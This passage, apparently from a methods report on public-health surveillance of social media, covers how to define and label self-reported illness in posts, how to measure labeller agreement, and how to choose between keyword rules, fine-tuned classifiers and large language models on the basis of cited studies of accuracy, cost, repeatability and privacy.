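| "39 degrees and coughing like a seal. Send soup." | Yes: fever and cough | Self-report |
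| "Pretty sure I've got flu, everything aches" | Yes: the author names flu | Self-report |
| "Flu has flattened my husband so I'm on school runs all week" | No: someone else's illness | Report about others |
| "Had flu over Christmas and my chest still isn't right" | No: too long ago | Self-report |
| "'I couldn't lift my head': nurse urges public to get flu jab" | No: reported speech | News or literature |
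| "Day four and no better" | Unclear: no illness named | No category fits |

There are two cases under the guide. There would be three if household members counted, four if past illness also counted, and none if the agency required a test or a diagnosis. These differences come entirely from the rule, since no classifier has been used yet.

The second post is the most debatable because many people call any heavy cold "flu". A strict rule would not count its author as a case. The loose rule is probably good enough for following a trend, but it would be a poor choice for estimating how many people have influenza.

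Labellers will soon meet posts that the guide doesn't cover, and someone then has to amend it. Official definitions change too. CDC published its first definition of SARS on 21 March 2003, modified it two weeks later and changed it several more times by June. A team that amends its guide should relabel the earlier posts so that a shift in counts caused by the new rule isn't mistaken for a change in the disease.

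### The three-way scheme

*Overview of the Sixth Social Media Mining for Health Applications (#SMM4H) Shared Tasks* (Magge, Klein and colleagues, 2021) describes how clinicians sorted 16,067 tweets mentioning COVID-19 symptoms into self-reports, reports about other people, and mentions of news or scientific literature. Competitors trained their classifiers on 9,567 of the tweets and tested them on the other 6,500.

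Three categories preserve information that a yes-or-no label discards. An agency can use the self-reports alone or add the reports about other people to approximate personal health mentions. It can also see when a jump in flu posts consists mostly of news. But the scheme has no rule about time, so an infection from last year still counts as a self-report, and it has no category for ambiguous posts such as "Day four and no better". A team could fix both problems by adding a date question and an "unclear" option.

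The best classifier scored 0.95 on this three-way task, while the best score in the same competition for detecting potential COVID-19 cases under Klein's household rule was 0.79. Most of this gap comes from how the organisers calculated the two scores, so it is not good evidence that three-way labels are much easier to learn. The 0.79 is an F1 score for the potential cases only. The 0.95 is a micro-averaged F1 score, which pools the decisions for all three categories and equals accuracy when every tweet gets exactly one label. The household classifier had a precision of 0.78 and a recall of 0.79 on 1,795 tweets, 308 of them potential cases. This works out at about 133 errors, or an accuracy of roughly 93%, compared with 95% on the three-way task.

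### Two labellers and the kappa statistic

Teams have at least two people label some or all of the posts without seeing each other's answers, because with only one labeller per post, nobody can tell which labels depend on that person's habits. Klein and colleagues did this for 3,644 of their 8,976 tweets in the household study. Tian and colleagues gave their labellers an hour of training and a quiz, then had three people, at least one of them a native English speaker, label every influenza tweet. They were less thorough with the 11,939 COVID-19 tweets. One researcher first went through them all and marked 4,398 as obviously not cases, and two people labelled only the rest.

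The usual measure of agreement is kappa, which corrects for the agreement two people would reach by chance.

| | Ben: self-report | Ben: not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana: self-report | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Ana: not | 5 | 75 | 80 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

They agree on 90 posts, so their observed agreement is 0.90. If each had picked 20 posts at random, both would have said "self-report" for 0.20 × 0.20 = 4% of posts and "not" for 0.80 × 0.80 = 64%, which makes a chance agreement of 0.68. Kappa is the agreement they achieved beyond chance, divided by the most they could have achieved:

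kappa = (0.90 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.69

Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two labellers, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Fleiss' kappa is used for three or more.

Kappa depends heavily on how common the category is. Suppose Ana and Ben each find only six self-reports and have one in common. They still agree on 90 of the 100 posts, but kappa falls to 0.11. This is a fair result, because they agree on almost none of the posts the agency cares about. However, kappas from projects with very different shares of self-reports aren't directly comparable.

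Klein and colleagues reported a kappa of 0.77 for the household rule, and three labellers reached 0.79 in Klein's later study of diagnoses. People commonly call such values "substantial" agreement, which overstates the agreement. If both labellers put about 16% of the tweets in the category, a kappa of 0.77 means they disagreed on roughly 6% of the tweets they both labelled, or about 225 tweets in a set with fewer than 600 potential cases. The team resolved these disagreements, but only one person had read the other 5,332 tweets, so similar mistakes there went unnoticed.

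The SMM4H tasks suggest that classifiers do better where human annotators agree more. Kappa was 0.90 and the best F1 score 0.93 for tweets reporting a miscarriage or another adverse pregnancy outcome, compared with 0.77 and 0.79 for potential COVID-19 cases, and 0.74 and 0.57 for side effects of drugs in Russian tweets. Three tasks are weak evidence, particularly as the category also became rarer from the first to the last. But the pattern makes sense, because deciding whether someone was "potentially exposed" takes more judgement than recognising a report of a miscarriage.

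High agreement doesn't show that the labels are right. Two people who both think an antibody test detects a current infection will give the same wrong labels.

Once a team has calculated kappa, it has to settle the disagreements. Tian and colleagues brought in another labeller. Xie and colleagues had two people label the tweets a second time, and all the labellers voted wherever the new label differed from the old one. Labellers can also discuss their disagreements, which takes longer than voting but can show that the guide is ambiguous. For the Russian tweets, the SMM4H organisers merged three crowd workers' labels using a statistical method that Dawid and Skene published in 1979. It estimates each worker's error rates from the pattern of agreement and gives more weight to the more reliable workers. Whichever method a team uses, it should keep the original labels, because the final ones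 don't show which posts were difficult.

### Experts, crowd workers and LLMs

Experts understand medical details such as what an antibody test measures, but they are few and expensive. Crowd workers, who do small paid tasks on sites such as Amazon Mechanical Turk, can label thousands of posts in days, but they know less about the subject and have less reason to study a long labelling guide. An LLM is faster still and applies the same instructions to every post, so a mistake in the instructions can affect all the labels.

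Espinosa and Salathé (2024) compared all three in *Use of large language models as a scalable approach to understanding public health discourse*. They took 1,000 English tweets about vaccination and asked whether each writer was positive, neutral or negative towards it. The writer's attitude to vaccination can differ from the tone of the tweet. For example, someone angry at still being unvaccinated sounds negative but favours vaccines.

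The experts were four people from the researchers' laboratory: two public health specialists (the authors), a professional labeller and an administrator. At least three of them agreed on 756 tweets. All four agreed on only 37% of those, or about 28% of the whole set. They seem to have had different ideas of what "neutral" meant. One public health specialist used it for 87.2% of the tweets and the other for 45.8%, while the administrator used it for 36.4%. The crowd workers had a written rule to choose "neutral" for news, facts and anything ambiguous, but the article mentions no such rule for the experts. A shared guide might have removed much of this disagreement.

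At least three crowd workers labelled each tweet, for four cents per label. They agreed with one another more than the experts did, mostly because they labelled nearly everything neutral. Here too, high agreement was little evidence of accuracy. The workers' recall for negative tweets was 0.08, so their labels would have been almost useless for monitoring opposition to vaccines.

The researchers also tested six LLMs with eight different prompts. On the tweets where at least three experts agreed, only GPT-4 did better than a program that labels everything neutral, and it did so with seven of the eight prompts. Developers have long since replaced all six models, so these results are mainly of historical interest. Every method, human or machine, did worse on the 756 tweets than on the smaller group where all four experts agreed, and this finding may stay relevant for longer.

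The experts split two against two on 214 tweets. For these, the researchers chose one of the two labels at random as the correct answer, and the LLMs' accuracy ranged from 0.22 to 0.52. These low scores are weak evidence about the better models, because even a model that always gave one of the experts' two answers would match the randomly chosen label only about half the time. A score of 0.52 is therefore about as high as any method could be expected to reach.

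Combining the three types of labeller is often sensible. Experts can write the guide and settle difficult posts, crowd workers can label most of the posts if the rule is simple, and an LLM can reread the posts to catch mistakes. But crowd labels may not be independent of LLMs. Espinosa and Salathé cite an estimate that up to 46% of crowd workers used LLMs for a writing task. If crowd workers also use LLMs to label posts, a team that tests an LLM against crowd labels is partly testing it against LLM output.

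### What to do with divided posts

Teams can force a divided post into a category, drop it or give it a graded label.

The most common choice is to force a label onto uncertain posts, and the default label affects the count. Tian's labellers used a five-point scale from "definitely yes" to "definitely no", with "unsure" in the middle. The researchers then reduced the answers to "yes" and "no or unsure" by majority vote. They therefore left any illness among the unsure tweets out of the share of true cases, and lost the distinction between convincing and plausible cases. Espinosa and Salathé used "neutral" as the agreed label when the experts were divided. This had less effect on their main results because they tested the divided tweets separately.

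Dropping posts that annotators disagree on from the test set makes a classifier look better than it is. If a classifier correctly labels 95% of 800 clear posts and 60% of 200 disputed ones, its accuracy is 95% when tested only on the clear posts and 88% when tested on all of them. In use, it has to classify both kinds. Dropping disputed posts from the training set is easier to defend, because contradictory examples can teach a model the wrong thing, but the test set should keep them.

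A graded label records how divided the labellers were. If three of five say yes, the post gets 0.6, and ten such posts add six cases to the total, whereas a majority vote would add ten. Developers can train a classifier on these fractions. However, each post needs several labellers, and 0.6 is easy to misread. It is the share of labellers who said yes, which may be quite different from the probability that the author is ill. CDC's suspected, probable and confirmed cases are a cruder but more practical form of grading for most agencies, because one labeller can assign them and agencies can report the count with and without the less certain cases.

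The best choice also depends on why labellers disagree. If they disagree about "Pretty sure I've got flu" because the guide is vague, a better guide will settle it. Nobody can classify "Day four and no better" from the text alone, however many people read it, so it belongs in an "unclear" category. The team should report its results with and without that category.

### Treating every labeller as an imperfect test

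All the measures in this report so far are calculated as if the reference labels were correct. Errors in those labels can make a good classifier look worse than it is. Suppose 200 of 1,000 posts are self-reports and a classifier labels all 1,000 correctly. The person making the reference labels finds 160 of the 200 and wrongly labels 40 other posts as self-reports. Judged against those labels, the perfect classifier has a precision and a recall of 80%.

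Medical researchers have the same difficulty when no test for a disease is fully reliable, and one of their solutions is Bayesian latent class analysis. "Latent" means hidden: each post is or isn't a self-report, but nobody observes this directly. The analysis treats people and software alike as imperfect tests and estimates the error rates of all of them together. It works roughly like this:

1. Several labellers, human or machine, classify the same posts independently.
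2. The researcher counts how often each pattern of answers occurs, for example "first yes, second no".
3. The researcher writes down how often each pattern should occur, given the true share and each labeller's recall and specificity. If two labellers make their mistakes independently, the share of posts that both flag is: true share × recall₁ × recall₂ + (1 − true share) × (1 − specificity₁) × (1 − specificity₂). The first part covers real self-reports and the second covers posts that both flagged by mistake.
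4. A computer searches for values that make the observed counts likely.

Two labellers and one set of posts do not give enough information to estimate the true share of cases and each labeller's recall and specificity. Those are five unknowns, but the counts of the four possible label patterns give only three independent facts, since the fourth count follows from the other three and the total. In 1980 Hui and Walter showed that adding a second set of posts with a different true share solves the problem, as long as the labellers' error rates stay the same. The second set adds three facts and only one unknown, its own true share, which makes six facts for six unknowns.

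In a Bayesian model, the researcher starts with a range of plausible values for each unknown, called a prior, and the data then narrow it. Any set of values that fits the data has a mirror image that fits equally well, in which "yes" means "no" and all the labellers are usually wrong. The priors exclude this mirror image by requiring typical recall and specificity to be above 0.5. The model produces a best estimate for each unknown and a 95% credible interval, which contains the true value with 95% probability if the model and the priors are right.

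### Seven labellers and two periods

In *A Bayesian latent class analysis approach*, Denis-Robichaud, Carabin and colleagues (2026) applied the method to Canadian tweets about COVID-19. The tasks were to identify a tweet's topic and to decide whether it supported public health measures. Five of the seven labellers for each task were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, and the sixth was the LLM GPT-4o mini. The seventh was a keyword filter for topic and a sentiment model from 2018 for support. One set of tweets came from the winter of 2020–21, when most adults couldn't yet get a vaccine, and the other from the summer of 2021, when all adults could.

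All five workers labelled 443 tweets for topic and 801 for sentiment. They agreed closely on topic, with a kappa of 0.91 for vaccination, 0.89 for mask-wearing and 0.81 for social distancing, but much less on sentiment, with a kappa of 0.44. Experts might not have agreed much more. The researchers cite a study in which six experts labelled the sentiment of COVID-19 tweets, with agreement between 0.33 and 0.62.

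The table gives the estimated recall and specificity of the LLM and the older tool. The older tool is the keyword filter for topics and the 2018 model for sentiment.

| Category | LLM recall | LLM specificity | Older tool's recall | Older tool's specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccination | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| Mask-wearing | 0.73 | 0.99 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Social distancing | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.73 | 0.86 |
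| Supports measures | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.40 | 0.69 |
| Neutral | 0.65 | 0.85 | 0.64 | 0.44 |
| Against measures | 0.63 | 0.84 | 0.43 | 0.93 |

The LLM was clearly better than a list of keywords at identifying only one topic, vaccination. It classified sentiment better than the 2018 model in most respects but missed more than a third of the tweets in each category. The workers were more cautious than the LLM about labelling tweets as opposing health measures. Their specificity was between 0.94 and 1.00, but most of them found only 54% to 61% of these tweets, compared with the LLM's 63%. A conventional test would have used the workers' labels as the ground truth and counted some of the LLM's correct answers as false positives. Current LLMs may well do better than the one tested.

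### What can go wrong

The analysis relies on error rates staying the same in both periods while the true share changes. These two conditions can conflict. Vaccines were still only promised in the winter, but most people had received one by the summer, and the way people joked and argued about them probably changed too. If the tweets became harder to read, the extra errors would appear in the model's estimate as a difference in the true share. But if the true share hardly changes, the second period adds little information.

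Two labellers can also make the same mistake on the same post. A model that assumes their errors are independent then treats their agreement as evidence that they are right, and overestimates their accuracy. All seven labellers here read the same words, and several could mislabel the same sarcastic tweet. Denis-Robichaud and colleagues therefore allowed the errors of every pair of labellers to be correlated, which accounted for 84 of the model's 108 unknowns. Seven labellers can produce 128 patterns of labels, so the two periods supply 254 independent pattern frequencies, in principle enough to estimate the 108 unknowns. But many of the patterns must be rare or absent in 443 tweets, which gives the priors more influence on the estimates.

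The mask-wearing results suggest that this happened. The keyword filter flagged 156 tweets and the LLM 175. If both had almost perfect specificity and a recall of around 0.7, there would have to be more than 220 tweets about masks. The workers' estimated recall was also only 0.67 to 0.73, although they agreed with one another almost completely. For these estimates to be right, all seven labellers would have to have missed largely the same tweets. It is more likely that the tweets neither people nor software labelled as being about masks were about something else. The estimated recall for this topic rose when the researchers treated the two periods as one. When they tried different priors, the mask-wearing model did not converge, meaning repeated runs did not settle on a common answer.

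Latent class analysis can correct for careless labellers but not for an unclear question. The hidden category is a statistical construct, a grouping that explains the pattern of answers, and the researcher assumes that it corresponds to the rule in the guide. If some labellers count household members and others don't, the model may produce a category that matches neither rule, and the output won't show the mismatch.

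Anyone who uses the method can check its estimates against the raw counts. The keyword filter flagged 51 of the 443 tweets as about social distancing. With a specificity of 0.86, it would have flagged at least 62 even if none of the tweets had been about it. The estimates for tweets against health measures conflict with the counts in a similar way, while those for vaccination fit well. The vaccination figures are therefore the most trustworthy in the table, and the social distancing figures need rechecking before anyone uses them to correct a count.

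## Choosing between keyword rules, trained classifiers and large language models

A team with a labelling guide can turn it into keyword rules, use it to label training posts for a classifier, or give it to an LLM as instructions. The table compares these approaches in broad terms.

| | Keyword rules | Fine-tuned classifier | LLM with instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Good for standard phrases, poor for indirect wording | Usually best in tests so far, given enough labelled posts | Often good without training, but uneven between categories |
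| Labelled posts needed | Hundreds, for testing | Hundreds for testing, often thousands for training | Hundreds, for testing |
| Cost of another million posts | Almost nothing | Low | Highest, but varies greatly by model |
| Repeatability | Exact | Near exact if the team keeps the model | Answers can vary, and a provider can change the model |
| Privacy | Posts stay with the team | Posts can stay with the team | Posts go to a company unless the team runs the model itself |
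| Inspection | Anyone can read the rules | Only by testing | Anyone can read the instructions, but not how the model applies them |

The accuracy row is the least certain because all the general-purpose LLMs in the health studies below date from 2024 or earlier, and developers have since released much stronger ones. The studies are therefore a better guide to the kinds of mistakes to look for than to how often a current model makes them.

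### Labelled examples or written instructions

In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Health-Related Text Classification Tasks*, Guo, Ovadje and colleagues (2024) compared trained classifiers with LLMs on six sets of tweets. Five sets were about self-reports, for example of depression, breast cancer or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), and the sixth was about changes in medication. Each set contained between 774 and 7,470 tweets. They fine-tuned RoBERTa and two similar language models on 80% of each set and tested them on the rest. They also trained a support vector machine, an older type of classifier that works from the words and short phrases in a post. They gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 a short instruction and no examples (zero-shot classification).

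GPT-4's F1 score averaged 0.15 below that of the best trained model, and GPT-3.5's averaged 0.26 below. GPT-4's lower scores were mainly due to lower precision. On the depression tweets, it found 98% of the self-reports with a precision of 0.69, while RoBERTa found 88% with a precision of 0.76, so their F1 scores were almost equal (0.81 and 0.82).

GPT-4 probably did worse partly because of its instructions. For COVID-19, it had to judge whether the user was "self-reporting a potential case" without a definition of one, while the labels followed the broad household rule of Klein and colleagues. RoBERTa could learn this rule from thousands of labelled tweets, but GPT-4 couldn't infer it from the instructions. A more capable model couldn't either, so a fair comparison has to give the LLM the same guide as the human labellers.

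Rasul and colleagues (2025), in *From digital traces to public vaccination behaviors*, gave their models a version of the guide and some examples. They used three OpenAI models available in September 2024: GPT-4o, the smaller GPT-4o mini, and a version of GPT-4o mini that they fine-tuned on 3,200 labelled tweets about COVID-19 vaccines. The models classified whether users had been vaccinated, whether they intended to be, and whether they were passing on information. On 800 test tweets, the fine-tuned model had the best score on 11 of 12 measures. GPT-4o had slightly better recall for intentions.

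This is good evidence that labelled examples can improve classification even when the model already has a full set of instructions. The scores for intentions are uncertain, though, because only 39 of the 4,000 labelled tweets expressed a refusal to get vaccinated. The test set therefore probably contained about eight such tweets, which determined a third of each averaged score for precision, recall and F1.

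### One model for many public health tasks

A fine-tuned classifier normally does one job. *PH-LLM*, published in npj Digital Medicine in February 2026, tried to train models that could do many. It trained six sizes of Qwen 2.5, from 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). Qwen 2.5 is a family of downloadable models that supports 29 languages. The training data consisted of 593,100 instructions paired with correct answers and covered 96 public health tasks. To save computing power, the study kept the original parameters fixed in compressed form and trained a much smaller set of added ones.

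The preprint reports tests of the models on 52,158 new examples from 19 English and 20 multilingual tasks. In English, the 14-billion-parameter and 32-billion-parameter models both averaged at least 56.0%, while GPT-4o and three large open models, including Llama 3.1 70B, reached at most 52.3%. On the multilingual tasks, the first two models scored at least 59.6% and the others at most 59.1%, so the margin could be as small as half a percentage point.

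The result for the 14-billion-parameter model is the most useful to a health agency, because the model did better than others about five times its size and an agency could run it on its own hardware without sending posts to anyone else. But an average of 56% is far too low to trust the model on a new task without testing it, and the model may do very well on some of the 19 tasks and badly on others. The extra training also did not always help. In English, the 7-billion-parameter PH-LLM averaged 48.7%, better than GPT-4o mini (46.9%) but worse than Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (50.7%), a general-purpose model of the same size and family.

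### Adverse drug events across languages

The SMM4H competitions, now called SMM4H-HeaRD, have expanded beyond social media to include sources such as clinical notes. *Overview of the 10th Social Media Mining for Health* (Klein, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2025) describes six tasks with 57 registered teams. *Overview of the 11th Social Media Mining for Health* (Lopez-Garcia, Acitores Cortina and colleagues, 2026) reports eight tasks and 110 teams a year later. Teams receive labelled data for training, then have five days to classify test data without seeing the labels, which makes it hard to adjust a system to the test.

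One task in both years was to find posts that mention an adverse drug event (harm from a medicine). In 2025, SMM4H-HeaRD supplied posts in German, French, Russian and English from platforms such as X and patient forums. Caron (2025), in *Multilingual and Monolingual Adverse Event Classification using Transformers*, fine-tuned XLM-RoBERTa-Large, a multilingual relative of RoBERTa, and reached a macro F1 score of 0.633. Macro F1 is the unweighted average of each group's F1 score, so a small group counts as much as a large one.

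The 2026 task added Mandarin, Japanese and Farsi, with no training posts in Farsi. Das, Aich and Chowdhury (2026), in *Vinland_Vector at #SMM4H-HeaRD 2026*, used the same language model as Caron, added translated posts to the training data and combined the outputs of several trained versions. They scored 0.609, compared with a competition mean of 0.547 and median of 0.580. This is lower than Caron's score, but the new languages probably made the task harder, so the two years' scores aren't comparable.

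Other tasks gave much higher scores. Caron's system for finding reactions to the shingles vaccine in Reddit posts scored an F1 of 0.951. Liang, Pan and colleagues won a task on food safety news with 0.958, using models such as RoBERTa (*CareLab at #SMM4H-HeaRD 2025*, 2025). News articles state their subject plainly, and posts about one vaccine describe a limited range of reactions. Descriptions of side effects from all other medicines vary much more, and a classifier also has to distinguish a side effect from the illness the medicine was meant to treat. A developer who quotes a score above 0.95 should therefore say what the task was. For adverse drug events, an agency would also need the score for its own language, since an overall score of 0.61 could combine 0.75 in one language with 0.40 in another.

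### When an average hides a failing category

*The shifting landscape of vaccine discourse* (Gyawali, Caragea and colleagues, 2025) used Llama 3.3 70B, a Meta model from December 2024, to decide whether posts on X were for vaccines, against them or neither. The researchers labelled 500 posts by hand and had the model classify them five times. Its average accuracy was 66%, twice what random guessing would give, but it was much worse on neutral posts than on the others.

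| Category | Posts in it, according to people | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Against vaccines | 141 | 0.55 | 0.93 |
| In favour of vaccines | 192 | 0.75 | 0.88 |
| Neither | 167 | 0.81 | 0.23 |

The model found 93% of the posts against vaccines but only 23% of the neutral ones. It sorted most neutral posts into one camp or the other, so nearly half of the posts it called anti-vaccine were nothing of the kind. These figures imply that it put about 240 posts in the "against" category, 1.7 times as many as people did. (The estimate is rough because the published figures don't quite agree: the recalls for the three categories give an accuracy of 67.4%, not 66.3%.)

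Some of the errors came from angry wording. After the minimum age for the vaccine went up, one user told the authorities to knock it off. The model labelled the post as opposition, but the human labellers concluded that the user wanted a vaccine. Gyawali and colleagues therefore use the model's output only to identify broad trends and warn against treating it as precise proportions.

Other models have different weaknesses. *Large Language Models' Varying Accuracy in Recognizing Risk-Promoting and Health-Supporting Sentiments* (2025) tested three models from 2024 on messages about human papillomavirus (HPV) vaccination and heated tobacco, which delivers nicotine without burning the leaf. For each topic and platform, three experts had labelled 200 messages as promoting a health risk and 200 as supporting health advice. The researchers later added 100 neutral ones. The table shows recall for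 the tweets.

| Topic | Model | Risk-promoting | Health-supporting | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPV vaccination | GPT-4 Turbo | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.44 |
| HPV vaccination | Gemini 1.0 Pro | 0.86 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| HPV vaccination | Llama 3 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.39 |
| Heated tobacco | GPT-4 Turbo | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| Heated tobacco | Gemini 1.0 Pro | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.57 |
| Heated tobacco | Llama 3 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.42 |

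Llama 3 was the best at recognising both kinds of opinion and the worst at recognising neutral tweets. Someone who tested the models only on opinionated tweets would choose it and then get poor results on a feed full of news. The article concludes that neutral messages were the hardest in every case, but in its own figures GPT-4 Turbo recognised neutral tobacco tweets more often than opinionated ones.

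Accuracy also varied by platform. GPT-4 Turbo recognised 93% of the messages opposing HPV vaccination on Facebook but 83% of those on Twitter. For messages in favour of vaccination, it did better on Twitter (90%) than on Facebook (84%). Longer Facebook posts may give a model more information, but length can't fully explain these results.

### Off-the-shelf tools in a health emergency

In *Comparison of Artificial Intelligence Tools With Human Coding*, Hutchinson, Lee and colleagues wanted to know how well a government analyst could do with tools that need little training. They tested an LLM (GPT-4), Microsoft Azure's text analysis service and three free programs that score a text using lists of positive and negative words. They used 400 Australian news items and 400 tweets from the Australian summer of 2022–23 about measures such as vaccines and masks. They published the results in April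 2026, but tested GPT-4 as it was available in March 2024.

Two people labelled each text's attitude to the measure, and their agreement (kappa) was 0.69 for news and 0.75 for tweets. None of the tools reached a kappa of 0.5 with the human labels. GPT-4 matched the human label on 55% of positive tweets and 38% of neutral ones, the best result in both categories. VADER, a word-list program designed for social media, had the best result on negative tweets, also 55%. On news, a word list did better than GPT-4 in every category.

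This result does not settle how well LLMs can classify health posts. The team removed punctuation and stop words, possibly including "not", before the analysis. They also counted a text as neutral only if its score was within 0.05 of zero on a scale from −1 to +1, so a single mildly positive word could push a news report out of the neutral category. Their guide counted criticism of anti-vaccine campaigners as positive towards vaccines, but a word list can only detect the hostile wording. The study realistically tests what a busy analyst would get from standard tools and settings, but one who left the text intact and gave the LLM the full guide might do considerably better.

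GPT-4 was more useful for summarising. Of the 20 themes it identified in the texts, 13 closely matched those found by a human analyst and seven partly matched, although one researcher did all the scoring. An agency might therefore use an LLM to identify the issues in a debate before relying on it to count how many people take each side.

### Too much influenza

Overcounting can be much worse for a rare category. In *Multilingual Symptom Detection on Social Media*, Jannah, Aco and colleagues (2025) used six LLMs to classify whether the writers of 640 short posts, each available in seven languages, had any of eight conditions, including fever, a cold and influenza. The models were GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Mistral Large and a smaller model from each of the three companies.

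The average F1 score was highest for English (0.75), followed by German (0.73), French (0.72), Japanese (0.71), Arabic and Indonesian (both 0.69) and Filipino (0.66). Large models averaged 0.74 and small ones 0.66, so model size affected the score about as much as language did.

Only 24 of the 640 posts came from someone with influenza. The models flagged about 92 in English and about 144 in Japanese, six times the true number. Their count of fever, by contrast, was within 10% of the true number in every language. The researchers measured this with "relative distance", which is the number of false positives minus the number of false negatives, divided by the number of real cases. For influenza it was 2.85 in English and 5.02 in Japanese, and the average over the seven languages was 3.96. (The article prints 3.596, probably because someone swapped two digits.)

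This is partly because few posts reported influenza. The models flagged 92 posts in English, which takes an error rate of only about 11% on the 616 posts without influenza. The same error rate would be far less noticeable for a runny nose, which 123 posts reported. But the models were also worse at recognising influenza, perhaps because they misclassified bad colds with a fever as flu.

Relative distance subtracts misses from false alarms, so a model can have a high score and still miss many real cases. The models' tendency to overcount therefore doesn't justify Jannah and colleagues' claim that a health agency can trust them when they detect nothing alarming. For the same reason, a score near zero, as for fever, may mean that the two kinds of error cancelled out.

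The language ranking also calls for some caution because the posts were not real tweets. Paid volunteers wrote them in Japanese, and translators produced most of the other versions, including one in formal Arabic that few people write online. Real posts would contain more slang and more ambiguous words. In Filipino, for example, "sipon" can mean either a cold or a runny nose, so even a perfect translation may not settle which label applies.

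### What a million posts cost

LLM providers charge by the token, which is a word or part of one. Most of the vaccine posts that Gyawali and colleagues collected had about 15 words after cleaning, so the instructions are usually much longer than the post. If the instructions take up 500 tokens and each post 25, classifying a million posts uses 525 million tokens, 95% of which are repeated instructions. At a hypothetical price of $0.40 per million tokens, this costs $210. Sending 20 posts with each copy of the instructions would reduce the cost to about $20, but the model may then mix up the posts, so the team should test it on batches of 20.

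A small fine-tuned classifier is cheaper to run. If a rented graphics processor costs $2 an hour and handles 500 posts a second, classifying a million posts takes 33 minutes and costs about a dollar. But someone has to label the training posts first. At the four cents per label that Espinosa and Salathé paid crowd workers, three labels for each of 8,000 posts would cost $960. At these prices, the classifier becomes cheaper than the $210 LLM after about five million posts, and cheaper than the $20 version after about 50 million. Expert labels cost more and would raise both thresholds.

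A team can also classify a sample of posts. Gyawali and colleagues had 18.7 million posts and considered it too expensive to run Llama 3.3 on all of them, so they drew 2,000 per month, or 240,000 overall. With a sample of 2,000, the margin of error for a monthly share is about two percentage points, which is small compared with the model's own errors. But sampling doesn't work for rare posts. If 3 in 10,000 posts are self-reports, a sample of 2,000 will often contain none.

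### Repeatability, privacy and inspection

Keyword rules give the same output every time. In practice, so does a fine-tuned classifier, as long as the team keeps using the same trained model. An LLM chooses its words partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Lowering it may not be enough to make results repeatable. Gyawali and colleagues tried four temperatures from 0 to 1, and at each one, accuracy over five runs had a standard deviation of about two percentage points. At a temperature of 0 the model should nearly always give the same answer, so most of this variation must have had another cause.

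Another option is to ask the model to classify each message several times and take the majority answer. For the HPV and tobacco messages, the researchers collected 20 answers per message and simulated votes among three of them. Voting among three answers reduces random variation but triples the cost, and it can't correct a mistake that the model makes every time. A provider can also alter or withdraw a model during a project. A team that downloads an open model, such as Llama or Qwen, can keep using the same version.

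A downloaded model also keeps posts on the team's own computers. Teams that use a company's LLM can limit what they send. Oh and colleagues sent only the text of each tweet. Hutchinson and colleagues removed user names, switched off the chat history and deleted each session afterwards. These precautions are sensible, but someone may still be able to find the author of a public post by putting its wording into a search engine. A downloaded model is therefore safer for sensitive subjects such as suicide or abortion.

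Keyword rules are the easiest to inspect because a developer can trace every false positive to the rule that caused it. With trained classifiers and LLMs, people mostly have to experiment, for instance by deleting the quotation marks from a post to see whether the label changes. An LLM can give a reason for its answer, which may help a reviewer spot a misreading, but that reason is also generated text and may not be what produced the label. *Detecting adverse drug events in social media* (2026), a review of 100 studies, lists explainability among the areas that need more work. LLM companies rarely publish their training data, so outsiders often can't tell whether it included the posts in a public test set.

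### When to use each

Keyword rules make sense when people use standard wording, when a team has little money or technical help, or when the team needs a clean set of examples and can accept missing many. The rules that Ribeiro and Zutshi wrote for YouTube comments worked well for that last purpose.

Word lists can also be good enough for tracking the general mood. Gyawali and colleagues cite research in which word-list scores averaged over 100 texts had a correlation of 0.98 with averages based on human labels. Word lists rate some texts too gloomy and others too cheerful, so the errors largely cancel out. Errors in keyword counts of illness are less likely to cancel out, because a headline about flu can only inflate the count.

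A fine-tuned classifier is the best choice when an agency plans to monitor a stable category for years, especially if there are many millions of posts to process. It's a poor choice if the case definition is likely to change, because people would have to relabel the training posts each time.

An LLM is most useful when there are no labelled posts yet. In the first weeks of an outbreak, a team can write instructions and start classifying posts the same day, and if the definition changes, it only has to edit the instructions. An LLM is also practical for small projects and for work in many languages, provided that someone tests it in each language.

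### Combining methods

A team can start with an LLM, have people label a few hundred posts to test it, and train a smaller classifier once it has enough labels. It can then switch to the classifier if it does better on the same test posts.

Guo and colleagues got poor results when they trained a small classifier on labels from an LLM instead of human labels. RoBERTa's F1 score was on average 0.16 lower with GPT-4's labels than with human ones. On the COPD tweets, it fell from 0.87 to 0.70, barely above the 0.68 that a program would get by flagging every tweet.

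The support vector machine had a higher F1 score when trained on GPT-4's COPD labels (0.68) than on human labels (0.65). But its recall was 1.00 and its precision was 0.52, the same as the share of tweets that were self-reports, so it was flagging nearly every tweet. A stronger LLM with a full labelling guide would probably produce better training labels. The team would still need human labels for the test, because testing against the LLM's labels would count any mistakes the classifier had copied from them as correct.

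An LLM can also write extra training posts. Guo and colleagues had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 produce up to five variations on each labelled tweet about depression or COPD, and gave each variation the original's label. RoBERTa did as well or better with GPT-4's additions, and as well or worse with GPT-3.5's. Five variations per tweet worked best for depression, but two worked best for COPD. In the example they print, the original tweet is about three years without antidepressants and has no hashtags, but all five of GPT-4's versions end with one, such as #HealingJourney. A classifier trained on many such tweets might learn to treat the hashtag as a sign of depression.

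Guo and colleagues suggest using an LLM as a first screen because GPT-4 missed few self-reports. On five of the six tasks, it had higher recall than the classifiers trained on human labels. A trained classifier could then remove false positives from the posts the LLM selects. This order may improve accuracy, but it is expensive because the LLM has to read every post.

Filtering posts with a small model before using a large one usually saves computation. Gyawali and colleagues' search for "vaccines" also found posts about a rock band called The Vaccines, so they used a small language model to measure how similar each post was to the phrase "The Vaccines music band" and discarded the closest matches, about 2% of the total. When they checked 100 discarded and 100 retained posts, 97 of the discarded posts and none of the retained ones were about the band. They then used Llama 3.3 on a sample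 of the remaining posts.

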